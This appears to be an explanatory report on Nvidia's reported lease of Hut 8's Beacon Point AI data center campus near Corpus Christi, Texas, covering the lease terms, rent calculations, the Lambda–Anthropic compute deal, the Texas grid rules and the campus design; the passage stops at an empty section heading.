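# Nvidia's Lease of Hut 8's Beacon Point AI Data Center Campus in Texas

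## What was announced, and who the parties are

Beacon Point is an AI data center campus that Hut 8, a Miami company that began in bitcoin mining, is building in Nueces County, Texas, near Corpus Christi. A single tenant leased the whole campus in two 15-year leases, signed in May and July 2026. Rent over the 15-year base terms totals $19.6 billion, and could reach $50.2 billion if the tenant used every renewal option. Hut 8 has not named the tenant, but the Financial Times reported on July 28 that it is Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for training and running AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of August that Lambda, a cloud company in which Nvidia has invested, would install Nvidia chips at the site and sell the computing power to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

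### The sequence of events

Hut 8 announced the first lease on May 6, 2026, which covers 352 megawatts for 15 years at $9.8 billion in rent. Sriram (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Hut 8 signs about $10 billion AI data center lease in Texas*, that the company's shares rose more than 30% before the market opened. Asher Genoot, Hut 8's chief executive, told Sriram that the company had "a 15-year obligation from a high-investment-grade counterparty". Hut 8 declined to name the counterparty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026).

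A megawatt is a million watts, very roughly the average draw of 800 American homes. Developers size AI data centers in megawatts rather than floor area because electricity tends to run out before space does, and because customers can work out from the available power how many chips they can run. Some headlines call Beacon Point a 704-megawatt campus and others a 1-gigawatt campus because they use different measures. The 704 megawatts is IT capacity, the power available to the computers themselves. The gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is utility capacity, the power the grid connection can deliver to the whole site, including cooling and losses. The two leases are stated in IT capacity.

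Hut 8 (2026) announced on June 9 that it had closed a sale of $4.25 billion in notes, a form of bond, to fund the project's construction. At the time, the May lease was the only one it had made public.

On July 20, the same tenant leased the other half of Beacon Point. The new 15-year lease covers 352 megawatts, which doubles the tenant's capacity to 704 megawatts and leaves the campus fully leased (Hut 8, 2026). Like the first lease, it is worth $9.8 billion over its base term. Quartz reported that Hut 8's shares rose about 5% before the market opened, a milder reaction than in May.

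The Financial Times published its story eight days later. Then, on August 31, the Wall Street Journal reported a $35 billion agreement under which Anthropic would buy computing from Lambda in Nueces County. The agreement runs for six years and covers about 350 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic's $35B Lambda Deal*. That is close to the size of one of the two leases, but it is unclear from the press reports whether Anthropic will use only half of the campus or take more later.

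The Beacon Point site has no power yet. In May, Hut 8 expected the site to get power in early 2027 and the first building to be finished later that year.

### Landlord, tenant, cloud provider, AI developer

At Beacon Point, four companies split the work of owning the data center, renting out computing in it and training models there. Google, by contrast, does all three at data centers it owns.

Hut 8, the landlord, finds the land, obtains the grid connection, constructs the building, and supplies the machines with power and cooling. Nvidia, the tenant, signs the lease and owes the rent. Lambda, the cloud provider, buys the chips, installs and runs them, and sells the use of them to others. It is what the industry calls a neocloud, a company like CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Anthropic, the AI developer, buys that computing to train its models and serve its users.

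A chipmaker would normally take part in such a deal only as the cloud provider's supplier. If press reports are right, Nvidia also rents the campus from Hut 8, the landlord, and collects payment from Lambda, the cloud provider. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA's Reported $50B Lease and the Nuclear-Powered AI Factory* explains that subleasing appeals to smaller cloud companies because they get space on a very large campus without having to sign a multibillion-dollar lease on their own credit.

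Hut 8 said in May that its tenant would install the computing equipment, whereas The Energy Mag, following the Journal, reports that Lambda will install chips it buys from Nvidia. Both accounts can be correct if Lambda is Nvidia's subtenant, since any equipment Lambda installed would still be covered by Nvidia's lease with Hut 8.

### Who the tenant is

Hut 8 has not named the tenant, but its May announcement, which the local development agency also posted, called it a "high-investment-grade tenant" (Hut 8, 2026). The company used the same description in July. Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. A grade of BBB− or better (Baa3 on Moody's scale) counts as investment grade, and many pension funds and insurers require it before they lend. "High investment grade" is not a formal category, but it places the tenant well above that minimum. The description fits a large,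 established technology company far better than a neocloud.

The press identified Nvidia as the tenant. *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (Rajan and Mukherjee, 2026), a Reuters article, relayed a Financial Times story that cited five people familiar with the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and Hut 8 did not respond to a request for comment made outside business hours. An Nvidia spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied it, and said the company was "working with ecosystem partners to accelerate the deployment of efficient AI infrastructure" through DSX, its reference design for very large AI data centers.

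That reply slightly supports the story. Asked about a lease, the spokesperson talked about Nvidia's DSX design, which connects Nvidia to the site because Hut 8 had already said it was building Beacon Point to that design. But the evidence is weak, because anyone planning to fill a building with Nvidia's chips might want Nvidia's design, and companies often answer questions about unannounced deals with a general statement.

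金融界's *传英伟达(NVDA.US)签署500亿美元德州数据中心租约，或为AI算力扩张铺路* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a person familiar with Nvidia's strategy said the size of the commitment reflected the structural demand for AI computing that "we" see among customers. The "we" suggests that this person probably works at Nvidia or speaks for it, and the remark treats the commitment as a fact. But the wording has been translated, and a single pronoun is weak evidence of who the person is.

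The Wall Street Journal's report of August 31 counts for more because it made the Journal the second newspaper to name Nvidia as the leaseholder. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*, based on reporting by the news agency AFP, says the Journal reported that Nvidia leases the data center from Hut 8 and that Lambda pays Nvidia an unknown amount for access. AFP and Reuters each had their own source for the deal between Anthropic and Lambda, and Reuters' source also placed the project at Hut 8's site in Nueces County, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Neither agency attributes any information about the lease to its source. The evidence for the lease comes from the Financial Times and the Journal, and it is not publicly known whether the two papers shared any sources.

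In July, The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8's $50bn Texas data centre* followed the Financial Times in naming Nvidia as the tenant. In September, the same outlet's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) gave the one conflicting account, in which Lambda holds the lease and Nvidia secured the capacity through a separate arrangement with Hut 8. The September account is most likely a mistake, because it is hard to reconcile with what Hut 8 has disclosed. Lambda is a startup that was in talks to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, according to Turner's *Anthropic Strikes $35bn Lambda Compute Deal*. It does not fit the description of a high-investment-grade tenant, and the base-term rent on the two leases is well above that $12 billion.

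Neither Hut 8 nor Nvidia appears to have confirmed the identification since, based on news coverage up to early December. When the Lambda story broke, Anthropic declined to comment and the other three companies did not immediately respond, according to Turner. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026) noted that none of the four had commented publicly as of September 2. Nvidia is very probably the tenant, but the identification rests on unnamed sources.

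The Next Web guessed in July that Hut 8 did not name the tenant because the lease contains a confidentiality clause, since Hut 8 had strong commercial reasons to advertise such a tenant. King & Spalding, the law firm that represented Hut 8 on the construction contract for the first half of the campus, supports this guess by describing the tenant as "confidential". Hut 8 also named the companies involved in its previous AI project, which makes a clause specific to this lease more plausible.

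### Hut 8, from bitcoin to AI

Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialized computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoin. Miners can all buy much the same machines, so their profits depend largely on the price of electricity. They therefore became good at finding large amounts of cheap power and getting connected to it.

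Hut 8 started in bitcoin mining, and in November 2025 Hut 8 (2025) still listed it first among the uses it served, alongside high-performance computing. The company had 1,020 megawatts of energy capacity under management and a reserve of 13,696 bitcoin, worth $1.6 billion at the end of September. It also had a pipeline of possible sites totalling 8,650 megawatts. It was still investigating 5,865 megawatts of that, had exclusive rights to negotiate over another 1,255, and had moved 1,530, less than a fifth of the total, to the last stage, development.

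Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings* listed the sites then under development: 300 megawatts at River Bend in Louisiana, 40 megawatts in Illinois, and two sites at undisclosed locations in Texas, one of 180 megawatts and one of one gigawatt. The one-gigawatt site matches Beacon Point in size and state, so Hut 8 was very likely already planning the campus months before it had a tenant.

According to The Next Web's September article, AI developers wanted the grid connections, land and power contracts that miners had spent years assembling, which are now harder to get than chips. Quartz reports that technology companies, which once competed over semiconductors, now also compete over electricity, access to transmission lines and sites ready for construction. Hut 8 is one of several miners to profit from this demand. Anthropic signed a 20-year, $9.1 billion deal with Riot Platforms, another miner.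 Cipher Digital, a former miner, sold $810 million in high-risk bonds to build a campus in Texas.

Beacon Point is a new development rather than a converted bitcoin mine. King & Spalding calls Hut 8's approach "power-first, greenfield development", which means securing electricity for an empty site and then building on it. Hut 8's experience in mining mainly gave it the ability to find such sites and get them connected.

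River Bend was the first campus Hut 8 leased this way. *Hut 8 Taps Anthropic and Fluidstack to Build Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers* (Oramas, 2025) reported the deal in December 2025 as a 15-year, $7 billion lease, which renewals could raise to $17.7 billion. The tenant is Fluidstack, a neocloud, which will run the computers for Anthropic. Google agreed to guarantee the lease payments, which protects Hut 8 and its lenders if Fluidstack fails to pay. Particle.news' *Hut 8 Strikes Google-Backed $7 Billion AI Data Center Deal* adds that the lease starts with 245 megawatts of IT capacity, that Fluidstack has a right of first offer on up to 1,000 more at River Bend, and that the partners could add another 1,050 elsewhere in Hut 8's pipeline. Hut 8 expects to deliver the first capacity at River Bend in the second quarter of 2027.

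The two campuses get a strong credit behind the rent in different ways.

| | River Bend, Louisiana | Beacon Point, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Hut 8 | Hut 8 |
| Tenant | Fluidstack | Nvidia, according to press reports |
| Guarantor of the rent | Google | None disclosed |
| Cloud provider | Fluidstack | Lambda, for about 350 MW |
| AI developer | Anthropic | Anthropic, for about 350 MW |
| IT capacity | 245 MW | 704 MW |
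| Rent over the base term | $7.0 billion | $19.6 billion |

Nvidia signed the Texas lease itself, while in Louisiana a neocloud signed the lease and a richer company backs it. If the reports about Lambda are right, Anthropic will be the final user at both sites, using roughly 595 of the 949 megawatts that Hut 8 had leased to AI tenants by July.

The Beacon Point leases are very large contracts for Hut 8. The company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $71 million, according to BTW Media, while the leases would bring in an average of about $1.3 billion a year once both halves are running.

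Hut 8 still mines bitcoin through a subsidiary, American Bitcoin, which earned $126 million in the third quarter of 2026 and held 8,427 bitcoin, according to Basis Desk's *American Bitcoin Posts $126M Q3 Profit, Holds 8,427 BTC* (2026). But AI has begun to displace the mining machines. On December 1 Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with another tenant it did not name, which it described as "a developer of frontier AI models". The lease covers about 200 megawatts of utility capacity that already has power, according to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), which draws on the company's regulatory filing.

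The same filing covers a notice to remove about 200 megawatts of the capacity that Hut 8 hosts for its subsidiary American Bitcoin, and payments of up to about $460 million over three years, presumably to compensate the subsidiary. The capacity being removed matches the size of the new lease, which suggests that the AI developer is taking over the miners' electricity. If so, a little over one year of income from the lease, which Hut 8 expects to average $400 million a year after property costs, would cover the cost of removing the mining machines.

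## The lease terms and how they add up to $50 billion

The two Beacon Point leases are almost identical. Each has a 15-year base term, rent that rises 3% a year, and three options for the tenant to extend the lease by five years each. The tenant has committed only to the first 15 years, but if it used every option, the rent on both leases would total $50.2 billion over 30 years.

In May, Hut 8 (2026) said the first lease alone was worth up to $25.1 billion with all renewals. In July, it said the second lease was on "substantially the same terms".

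### What the tenant pays besides rent

Both are triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. In Hut 8's *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on the day the company announced the first lease, Genoot said the tenant also pays the operating expenses, while Hut 8 maintains only the building's structural frame and the landscaping. An analyst noted that the published figures implied a margin of 100%. Genoot replied that more than 99.9% of the rent would become net operating income (NOI), which is lease revenue less the property costs the landlord cannot pass on.

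This is why Hut 8 gives $9.8 billion as both the value of each lease and the NOI it expects from that lease. The matching figures also show that the $9.8 billion is almost entirely rent. If it included the tenant's payments toward taxes or insurance, the NOI would be noticeably lower than the lease value.

Lenders favor this arrangement. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance that uses Beacon Point as an example, explains that a triple-net lease produces a fixed rent much like the payments on a bond. If the landlord paid the running costs instead, rating agencies would want a wider margin between the rent and the debt payments, and the landlord could borrow less.

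### Whether the tenant can leave early

Hut 8 (2026) described the first lease in its first-quarter results as "take-or-pay", which means the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the capacity. Genoot added on the earnings call that the company's contracts have "no termination for convenience", so a tenant cannot end a lease without giving a reason. Under these terms, if demand for AI computing collapsed after five years, the tenant would still owe ten more years of rent, or about $14 billion on the two leases.

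Both statements date from May, before the second lease existed, but they probably apply to it too because its terms are substantially the same. They are Hut 8's descriptions, and the company does not appear to have published either contract. Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator to report the second lease, attaches only the press release. The descriptions are still probably accurate, because investors were about to lend billions of dollars against the first lease, and one of the main things they needed to know was whether the tenant could end it early.

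A lease without termination for convenience can still end early for other reasons. Clifford Chance advises landlords to let a tenant terminate only if the landlord fails to fix serious or repeated breaches, or if an event outside anyone's control lasts a long time, and then only for the affected part of the site. The Beacon Point leases may well contain such rights.

Because the campus has no power yet, the landlord's most obvious risk is delivering late. Genoot referred on the call to damages for delay, which implies that Hut 8 owes its tenants compensation if it misses its dates. Hut 8 has not said whether a long delay would also let the tenant cancel, or whether the rent starts on a fixed date or only once a building is ready. The leases for a Michigan project settle these points in the landlord's favor. The rating agency KBRA, assessing $14 billion in notes for that project, noted that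 the leases gave the tenant limited termination rights and few ways to reduce the rent, and that the rent started on a set date.

Hut 8 says it gave its tenant no early exit from the lease, even though the tenant is very strong. About a year earlier, after reports that Microsoft and Amazon were cutting back or rethinking their leasing, Gaon (2025) predicted in *Early Terminations* that early exits from data center leases would become easier, especially for the largest technology companies. One deal does not refute a forecast about the whole market, but this one is consistent with a market in which sites with power had become hard to find.

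Hut 8 has also not disclosed whether the tenant may sublet the space or transfer the lease to another company. If Lambda is Nvidia's subtenant, the lease must allow subletting in some form. A transfer would matter more to Hut 8, because it could leave a weaker company owing the rent. Clifford Chance recommends that the landlord's consent to any transfer depend on an objective test of the new tenant's credit rating or wealth.

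The commitment also depends on the tenant's ability to pay over 15 years. Genoot told investors that by "high investment grade" Hut 8 means a rating of AA− or higher, and AA− is six steps above the lowest investment-grade rating. A company with that rating today could be much weaker in 2040, but at the start of the lease the tenant is about as creditworthy as any a landlord could find.

### Rebuilding the $50.2 billion

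Hut 8 has not published the rent for each year, but the 3% increase and the 15-year total are enough to work it out. Call the first year's rent R. The second year's rent is then 1.03 × R, the third year's is 1.03² × R, and so on. The total over n years is:

R × (1.03^n − 1) / 0.03

Over 15 years, each lease totals 18.6 times R. That total is $9.8 billion, so R is about $527 million. Over 30 years, each lease totals 47.6 times R, or about $25.1 billion. Two leases therefore total about $50.1 billion, which matches Hut 8's $50.2 billion apart from rounding.

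A quicker way to get the total for one lease is to scale up the base-term rent. Rent in each year from 16 to 30 is 1.03^15, or 1.558, times the rent 15 years earlier. The renewal years therefore cost 1.558 × $9.8 billion, or about $15.3 billion. Adding the base term's $9.8 billion gives the same $25.1 billion.

The match suggests that the 3% increases continue through the renewals. If the rent instead stayed at its year-15 level, the two leases would total about $43.5 billion. If it returned to its first-year level and rose again, they would total $39.2 billion.

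Hut 8's newest lease follows the same pattern. According to secwatch.observer, the 18-year lease announced on December 1 has a 3% annual increase and two 10-year renewal options. Exercising both options would raise the lease's value from $7.2 billion to about $21.3 billion. The same formula, applied over the full 38 years, also gives $21.3 billion.

It is still an inference that the increases continue after renewal. The match shows how Hut 8 calculated its total, but the contract could set the renewal rent another way, such as at the market rate of the time, and Hut 8 could have assumed 3% growth only for its announcement. A fixed increase is more likely, because Hut 8 presents the total as the leases' value if the tenant renews and doesn't mention any forecast of market rents. Clifford Chance also recommends fixed increases for extensions.

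If the increases do continue, the rent in selected years is as follows.

| Year of the lease | One lease | Both leases | Per kilowatt of IT capacity per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $527 million | $1.05 billion | $125 |
| 15, the last of the base term | $797 million | $1.59 billion | $189 |
| 16, the first renewal year | $821 million | $1.64 billion | $194 |
| 30, the last possible year | $1.24 billion | $2.48 billion | $294 |

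The "both leases" column adds together the same year of each lease, although those years will fall at different times. Quartr's *Hut 8 Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives a target of the third quarter of 2027 for the first data hall, or computer room, in the first half of the campus, and the second quarter of 2028 for the first one in the second half. If each base term starts around its target date, the first will end in 2042 and the second in 2043.

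Hut 8 usually quotes the average annual rent of $655 million per lease. The rent starts about 20% below that average and does not exceed it until the ninth year.

The last column of the table uses the industry's usual unit for comparing rents. The parties seem to have priced this deal by capacity too, rather than by the building. Genoot said Hut 8 first planned 224 megawatts of IT capacity for the first building, with a base-term value of $6.2 billion. A redesign raised the capacity to 352 megawatts and the value to $9.8 billion. Both versions work out at about $28 million per megawatt.

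Genoot also said that Hut 8 could probably have pushed for another $5 to $10 per kilowatt per month on some of its deals. If that were true of Beacon Point, the higher rate would have added between $390 million and $790 million in rent over the base term of each lease. Genoot said Hut 8 prefers terms both sides consider fair, so that customers come back. The claim is impossible to check, and a chief executive has an obvious reason to make it.

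### Committed and optional rent

The tenant has committed to $19.6 billion of the $50.2 billion. The other $30.6 billion, or 61% of the total, depends on renewal options that the tenant will not have to decide on until around 2040. Each lease has its own three five-year options, so the tenant could keep one half of the campus and give up the other. For both leases together, the first renewal would cost about $8.7 billion, the second $10.1 billion and the third $11.7 billion.

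Press coverage has sometimes confused the two amounts. A Reuters headline in July called the deal a "$50 billion lease". Bloomberg Law had distinguished them in May, giving "at least $9.8 billion" for the first lease in its headline and the higher figure only in the text.

Lenders mostly ignore the tenant's renewal options. According to Clifford Chance, rating agencies give these options little or no value, so developers borrow against the base term alone. KBRA likewise viewed the Michigan notes more favorably because their repayment did not depend on the tenant renewing.

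Hut 8 was still using the larger total in December. A machine-written summary of a company filing on secwatch.observer puts the value of all Hut 8's AI leases, with every renewal, at about $89.1 billion. Beacon Point's $50.2 billion, River Bend's $17.7 billion and the new lease's $21.3 billion add up to almost exactly that. For the base terms alone, the summary gives $35.4 billion, about $1.6 billion more than the announced leases add up to, and does not explain the difference.

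### What the rent is worth at the start

A dollar of rent due in the 2050s is worth much less than a dollar due in 2028, because money received earlier can earn interest in the meantime. Adding up 30 years of rent counts both dollars equally. Present value adjusts for the difference by reducing each payment according to how far away it is.

The calculation needs an interest rate, and a reasonable choice is 6.129%, the rate on the bonds Hut 8 sold in June to build the first half of the campus. At that rate, a dollar due in 15 years is worth 41 cents today, and a dollar due in 30 years is worth 17 cents. For rent that grows 3% a year, the present value of n years is:

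R × (1 − (1.03 / 1.06129)^n) / (0.06129 − 0.03)

The rent has a present value of about $12.2 billion for the two base terms and about $20 billion for the full 30 years. The renewals account for the $7.8 billion difference, which is 39% of the total present value, compared with 61% of the rent before discounting.

These figures assume that the tenant pays rent at the end of each year and that the value is measured at the start of each lease. Monthly payments would raise the figures slightly. Measuring from the end of 2026 would lower the value of the base terms to roughly $11.5 billion, because rent starts in 2027 and 2028.

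A more important assumption is that the tenant uses every renewal. The bond rate reflects the risk of lending against rent that a strong company has promised to pay, but the tenant has not promised to pay the renewal rent. Discounted at 10%, the renewals would be worth only about $3.5 billion. Even that figure assumes the tenant renews, so $20 billion is best read as the present value of the most the tenant could pay.

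Inflation also reduces the real value of the later rents. If prices rose 3% a year, the $2.48 billion due in year 30 would buy about as much as the $1.05 billion due in year 1.

### What the totals leave out

The totals cover the right to occupy buildings with power and cooling, but not the computers inside, which cost far more. Genoot told investors that a large data center operator had called the building's cost small compared with the economics of the computing, because a late building would leave tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Whoever owns the chips at Beacon Point would have to replace them, probably several times, over a 30-year stay.

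The rent also excludes electricity. Genoot said Hut 8 has no exposure to short-term changes in power prices, which leaves the tenant or its customers to bear them. A campus that drew its full 1,000 megawatts around the clock would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $440 million, or more than 40% of the first year's rent on both leases. The actual bill will depend on the tenant's power contract and how heavily the computers are used.

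The other costs that the triple-net leases pass on to the tenant are also extra, and Hut 8 has not published estimates of them.

The totals do not subtract anything Nvidia earns from the site. If Lambda pays Nvidia for access, as the Wall Street Journal reported, Nvidia's net cost will be lower than the rent, possibly much lower.

### Why the tenant might renew, or leave

A renewal option is valuable to a tenant because it fixes a price without obliging the tenant to pay it. By the early 2040s, the tenant will know what comparable space costs and can choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose market rents start at $125 per kilowatt per month, the same as at Beacon Point. If they rise 4% a year, they will reach about $225 by year 16, when the tenant will be able to renew at $194. If they rise only 2% a year, they will reach about $168. Renewing both leases would then cost roughly $220 million a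 year more than the market rate, and the tenant would have good reason to leave or ask for a lower rent.

The renewal option is most valuable when replacement sites are hard to find. A tenant that lost Beacon Point would need another site with a grid connection of about a gigawatt, and would have to wait for someone to build on it. If the tenant had no right to renew, Hut 8 could demand a much higher rent in year 16 or lease the campus to a competitor. Moving would also interrupt the computing, and at this scale the interruption could cost the tenant or its customers more than paying a moderately high rent.

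Large tenants tend to stay where they are. Academy Securities, an investment bank, reports that they usually prefer to expand on their existing campus rather than add space with another provider. The first Beacon Point lease gave the tenant a right of first offer on the rest of the campus, meaning an early chance to bid for it, and a short period of exclusivity. The tenant leased the other half within eleven weeks.

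Academy Securities also notes that tenants may move to newer buildings over time, which may be the most likely reason for the options to lapse. Data center designs change quickly. Before the first building was finished, Hut 8's redesign fitted 57% more IT capacity onto the same land with the same utility capacity. By 2042 the buildings will be about 15 years old, and the chips of that time may need kinds of power and cooling that nobody planned for in 2026. The grid connection will probably hold its value better than the buildings, so a tenant might want to stay, but only if Hut 8 paid to rebuild the site.

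The tenant might also let the leases lapse if it needs less computing space, or if new power plants and transmission lines make sites like this one common. Customers' commitments are of little use in predicting renewal, since Anthropic's reported contract with Lambda runs for only six years.

The renewal options limit what Hut 8 can gain if market rents rise and don't protect it if they fall. The tenant is most likely to renew when the agreed rent is below the market rate, so Hut 8 could collect the whole $30.6 billion and still earn less than it would have without the options. The tenant is most likely to leave when rents have fallen and a replacement would pay less.

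## The site, its power supply and its design

Beacon Point lies in Calallen, on the northwestern side of Corpus Christi, on farmland just outside the city limits of Robstown. Guajardo reports in *Company planning data center in Nueces County supports Abbott’s audit* that the site is opposite the Lon C. Hill power station and close to an AEP Texas substation and the O.N. Stevens Water Treatment Plant. Hector Gonzales of the Coastal Watch Association, a local conservation group, told Guajardo that the location seemed intentional. Access to electricity was very likely a reason for choosing it, because a short link to an existing substation is cheaper and faster to build than a long one.

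The site covers about 0.8 square miles. Converge Digest, a trade publication, gives its area as 521 acres, while Baxtel's *Hut 8*, an entry in a data center directory, gives 525.

The first phase is a single building with six data halls, plus a substation on the site. The halls will average about 59 megawatts of IT capacity each. Hailey Miller, Hut 8's senior director of regulatory and government affairs, told KRIS 6 News, a local television station, that the building would hold "the most compute power under one roof". The second phase will add as much capacity as the first.

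KRIS 6 News' *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion lease for AI data center campus* reported in May that the site has room for future expansion. But the two leases already use the whole 1,000-megawatt grid connection, so a third large building would need a bigger connection or its own power plant.

### Why a gigawatt yields 704 megawatts

The computers at Beacon Point can draw 704 of the campus's 1,000 megawatts. The other 296 megawatts cover losses in transformers and backup batteries, and run the pumps, fans and chillers that cool the buildings. Each half of the campus has 500 megawatts of utility capacity, of which 352 megawatts is IT capacity.

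Engineers usually use the inverse of this ratio, total power divided by the power that reaches the computers, and call it power usage effectiveness. A lower number is better. For Beacon Point it is 1,000 / 704, or 1.42. New liquid-cooled data centers often average 1.2 or less over a year, so 1.42 may look wasteful.

The campus probably has more utility capacity than IT capacity because its grid connection has to cover the hour of highest demand in the year. Cooling equipment works hardest on the hottest afternoons, and designers add a safety margin. Average consumption should therefore be lower than the ratio of IT to utility capacity suggests. Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana has a similar ratio, with 245 megawatts of IT capacity on 330 megawatts of utility capacity, or 74%.

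### What the grid connection secures

Hut 8 describes its contract with AEP Texas, which owns the power lines in the area, as an interconnection agreement "for electric delivery service". In most of Texas, the companies that own power lines are separate from those that generate and sell electricity. AEP Texas will carry up to 1,000 megawatts to Beacon Point, but another supplier must provide the electricity, and the agreement does not set its price.

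Wholesale electricity prices in Texas change every few minutes and can reach a cap of $5,000 per megawatt-hour during a shortage. At full load, one hour at the cap would cost $5 million, compared with $50,000 at a more typical price of $50 per megawatt-hour. A long-term contract could remove most of this risk, but neither Hut 8 nor Nvidia appears to have announced one for the site.

Hailey Miller told KRIS 6 News that the project should have no impact on local residents' rates because Hut 8 pays in advance for the grid upgrades its site needs. This keeps the cost of the upgrades off other customers' bills. However, a gigawatt of new demand, a little over 1% of Texas's record demand, could still affect wholesale prices. The effect on any one household may be small, but Hut 8 cannot guarantee that there will be none.

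### How Texas connects and curtails large users

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves most of the state. When a very large user asks to connect, the local utility studies whether its lines can carry the load, and ERCOT reviews the effect on the wider grid. The user may then have to wait for new lines, transformers or substations.

In 2025 Texas tightened these rules with Senate Bill 6, which covers new users of 75 megawatts or more. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control their site and put up money to show commitment. They must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas, since developers often apply in several places when they plan to build only one data center.

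The law also requires large users that connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT orders blackouts to protect the grid. In an emergency, ERCOT can also direct sites with enough backup generation to switch to it, or reduce their demand, before ordinary customers lose power. A separate voluntary program pays large users to cut consumption when a shortage looks likely.

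Beacon Point is expected to receive its first power in 2027, so these emergency rules should apply to it. The rules are consistent with Hailey Miller's statement to KRIS 6 News that homes, hospitals and schools would receive power before the data center, and that the site will have backup generation. The AEP Texas agreement therefore secures the right to draw a gigawatt in normal conditions, but not at all times.

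AI customers have more reason than bitcoin miners to resist such cuts. Anthropic's reported contract with Lambda works out at about $1,900 per megawatt-hour of IT capacity if the computers run around the clock. Electricity is a small part of that, so a moderately high power price would not persuade anyone to switch the machines off, whereas bitcoin miners often stop when the price rises.

Large data centers can also disturb the grid by disconnecting too quickly. When a fault on a power line makes the voltage dip, their protective equipment may switch the whole site to backup power. The grid then loses a large amount of demand almost instantly, which can destabilize power plants. Hut 8 told Guajardo that Beacon Point's design includes battery systems to reduce voltage effects. Batteries can help by keeping the site's draw steady through a short dip, though Hut 8 has not said how large they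 will be.

### Why a secured connection is scarce

By August 2026, ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Guajardo. Data centers accounted for roughly 90% of the requested capacity. Beacon Point's one gigawatt is about 0.2% of that total.

Many of these projects will never be built, because developers file duplicate and speculative requests, but the real ones still compete for the same engineering studies, transformers and transmission lines. Hut 8 already had its agreement, and the second lease needed no additional grid capacity. This helps explain why a chipmaker would consider renting a whole campus.

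Hut 8 obtained the connection partly because it pursued the site before it had an AI customer. In its August earnings call, Hut 8 (2026) said it first planned the site around bitcoin mining because it was unsure the location would suit AI. Genoot said location later became "more of a preference rather than a requirement" for AI customers. Mining gave Hut 8 a fallback use for the electricity, so it could commit to a site that other developers might have thought too risky.

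Texas politicians have since become warier of data centers. The Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott's Standards* (2026) reports that the developer Diode abandoned a project in July after Governor Greg Abbott issued a directive on data centers in June. On August 3, Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT to verify every data center that plans to connect to the grid, including its expected electricity and water use and any public financial assistance. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, wanted a special legislative session on the subject.

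The check covers Beacon Point, which is still waiting for its first power. Genoot welcomed the directive a week later. A developer waiting for power has little to gain from opposing the governor, but Hut 8 may also benefit from the check. It has a signed grid agreement, a tenant and construction funding, so its connection would become more valuable if the check removed weaker projects. The August directive does not limit projects already under construction, and a new law that did would be a larger danger to Hut 8.

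### How the DSX design works

Nvidia's DSX design covers a data center's building and power supply as well as its computers. Hut 8 says both halves of Beacon Point will follow DSX, though the company may adapt parts of it and has not published detailed plans.

Electricity reaches the substation at high voltage, and equipment lowers the voltage in stages on the way to the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. Many current AI racks distribute power within the rack at about 54 volts. At that voltage, a 120-kilowatt rack needs about 2,200 amps, which requires heavy copper bars. Nvidia is moving toward supplying racks with 800-volt direct current, which would reduce this to 150 amps for the same power and remove some conversion steps. Nvidia planned to begin this change in 2027, so the later halls at Beacon Point are more likely to use it than the first.

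In the liquid cooling system, coolant flows through metal plates attached to the chips, absorbs their heat and passes it to a separate water loop, which carries it outside. Liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air, so the racks can hold more chips and stand closer together. Nvidia says water as warm as 45°C can cool its Vera Rubin racks. Corpus Christi's air is rarely that hot, so outdoor fans can do much of the cooling without energy-intensive chillers.

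Thousands of chips may train one model together, constantly exchanging data, and short connections between them are faster and use less power than long ones. DSX therefore groups the racks tightly and repeats the same block of computers, power equipment and cooling across the building. Engineers can test this layout in a detailed computer simulation before construction begins.

Once the data center is running, software manages the chips, cooling and electrical equipment as one system. A conventional operator reserves enough power for every rack to reach its maximum at the same time, which rarely happens. With DSX, the operator can limit power to some racks while others are busy, which allows more chips on the same grid connection. The same controls can reduce the site's power use when the grid is short of power.

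### Where the extra 57% came from

The redesign of the first building raised its IT capacity from 224 to 352 megawatts without extra land or grid power. On the May earnings call, Hut 8 called Nvidia its "design and technology partner" for the project. Based on the capacity figures, Nvidia's more efficient equipment is unlikely to account for the whole increase.

If the original building also had 500 megawatts of utility capacity, its computers would have used only 45% of the connection, compared with 74% at River Bend. That would mean a power usage effectiveness of 2.23, far less efficient than a modern data center needs to be. The first plan probably left much of the grid connection unused because the building could not hold or cool enough computers.

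Denser, liquid-cooled racks would solve that problem. Most of the 57% gain probably came from using more of the available power rather than wasting less of it. The redesign was still valuable, since unused grid capacity earns no rent. Hut 8 is unlikely to repeat the gain because the campus now uses about as much of its grid connection as River Bend does.

### How many chips the campus could hold

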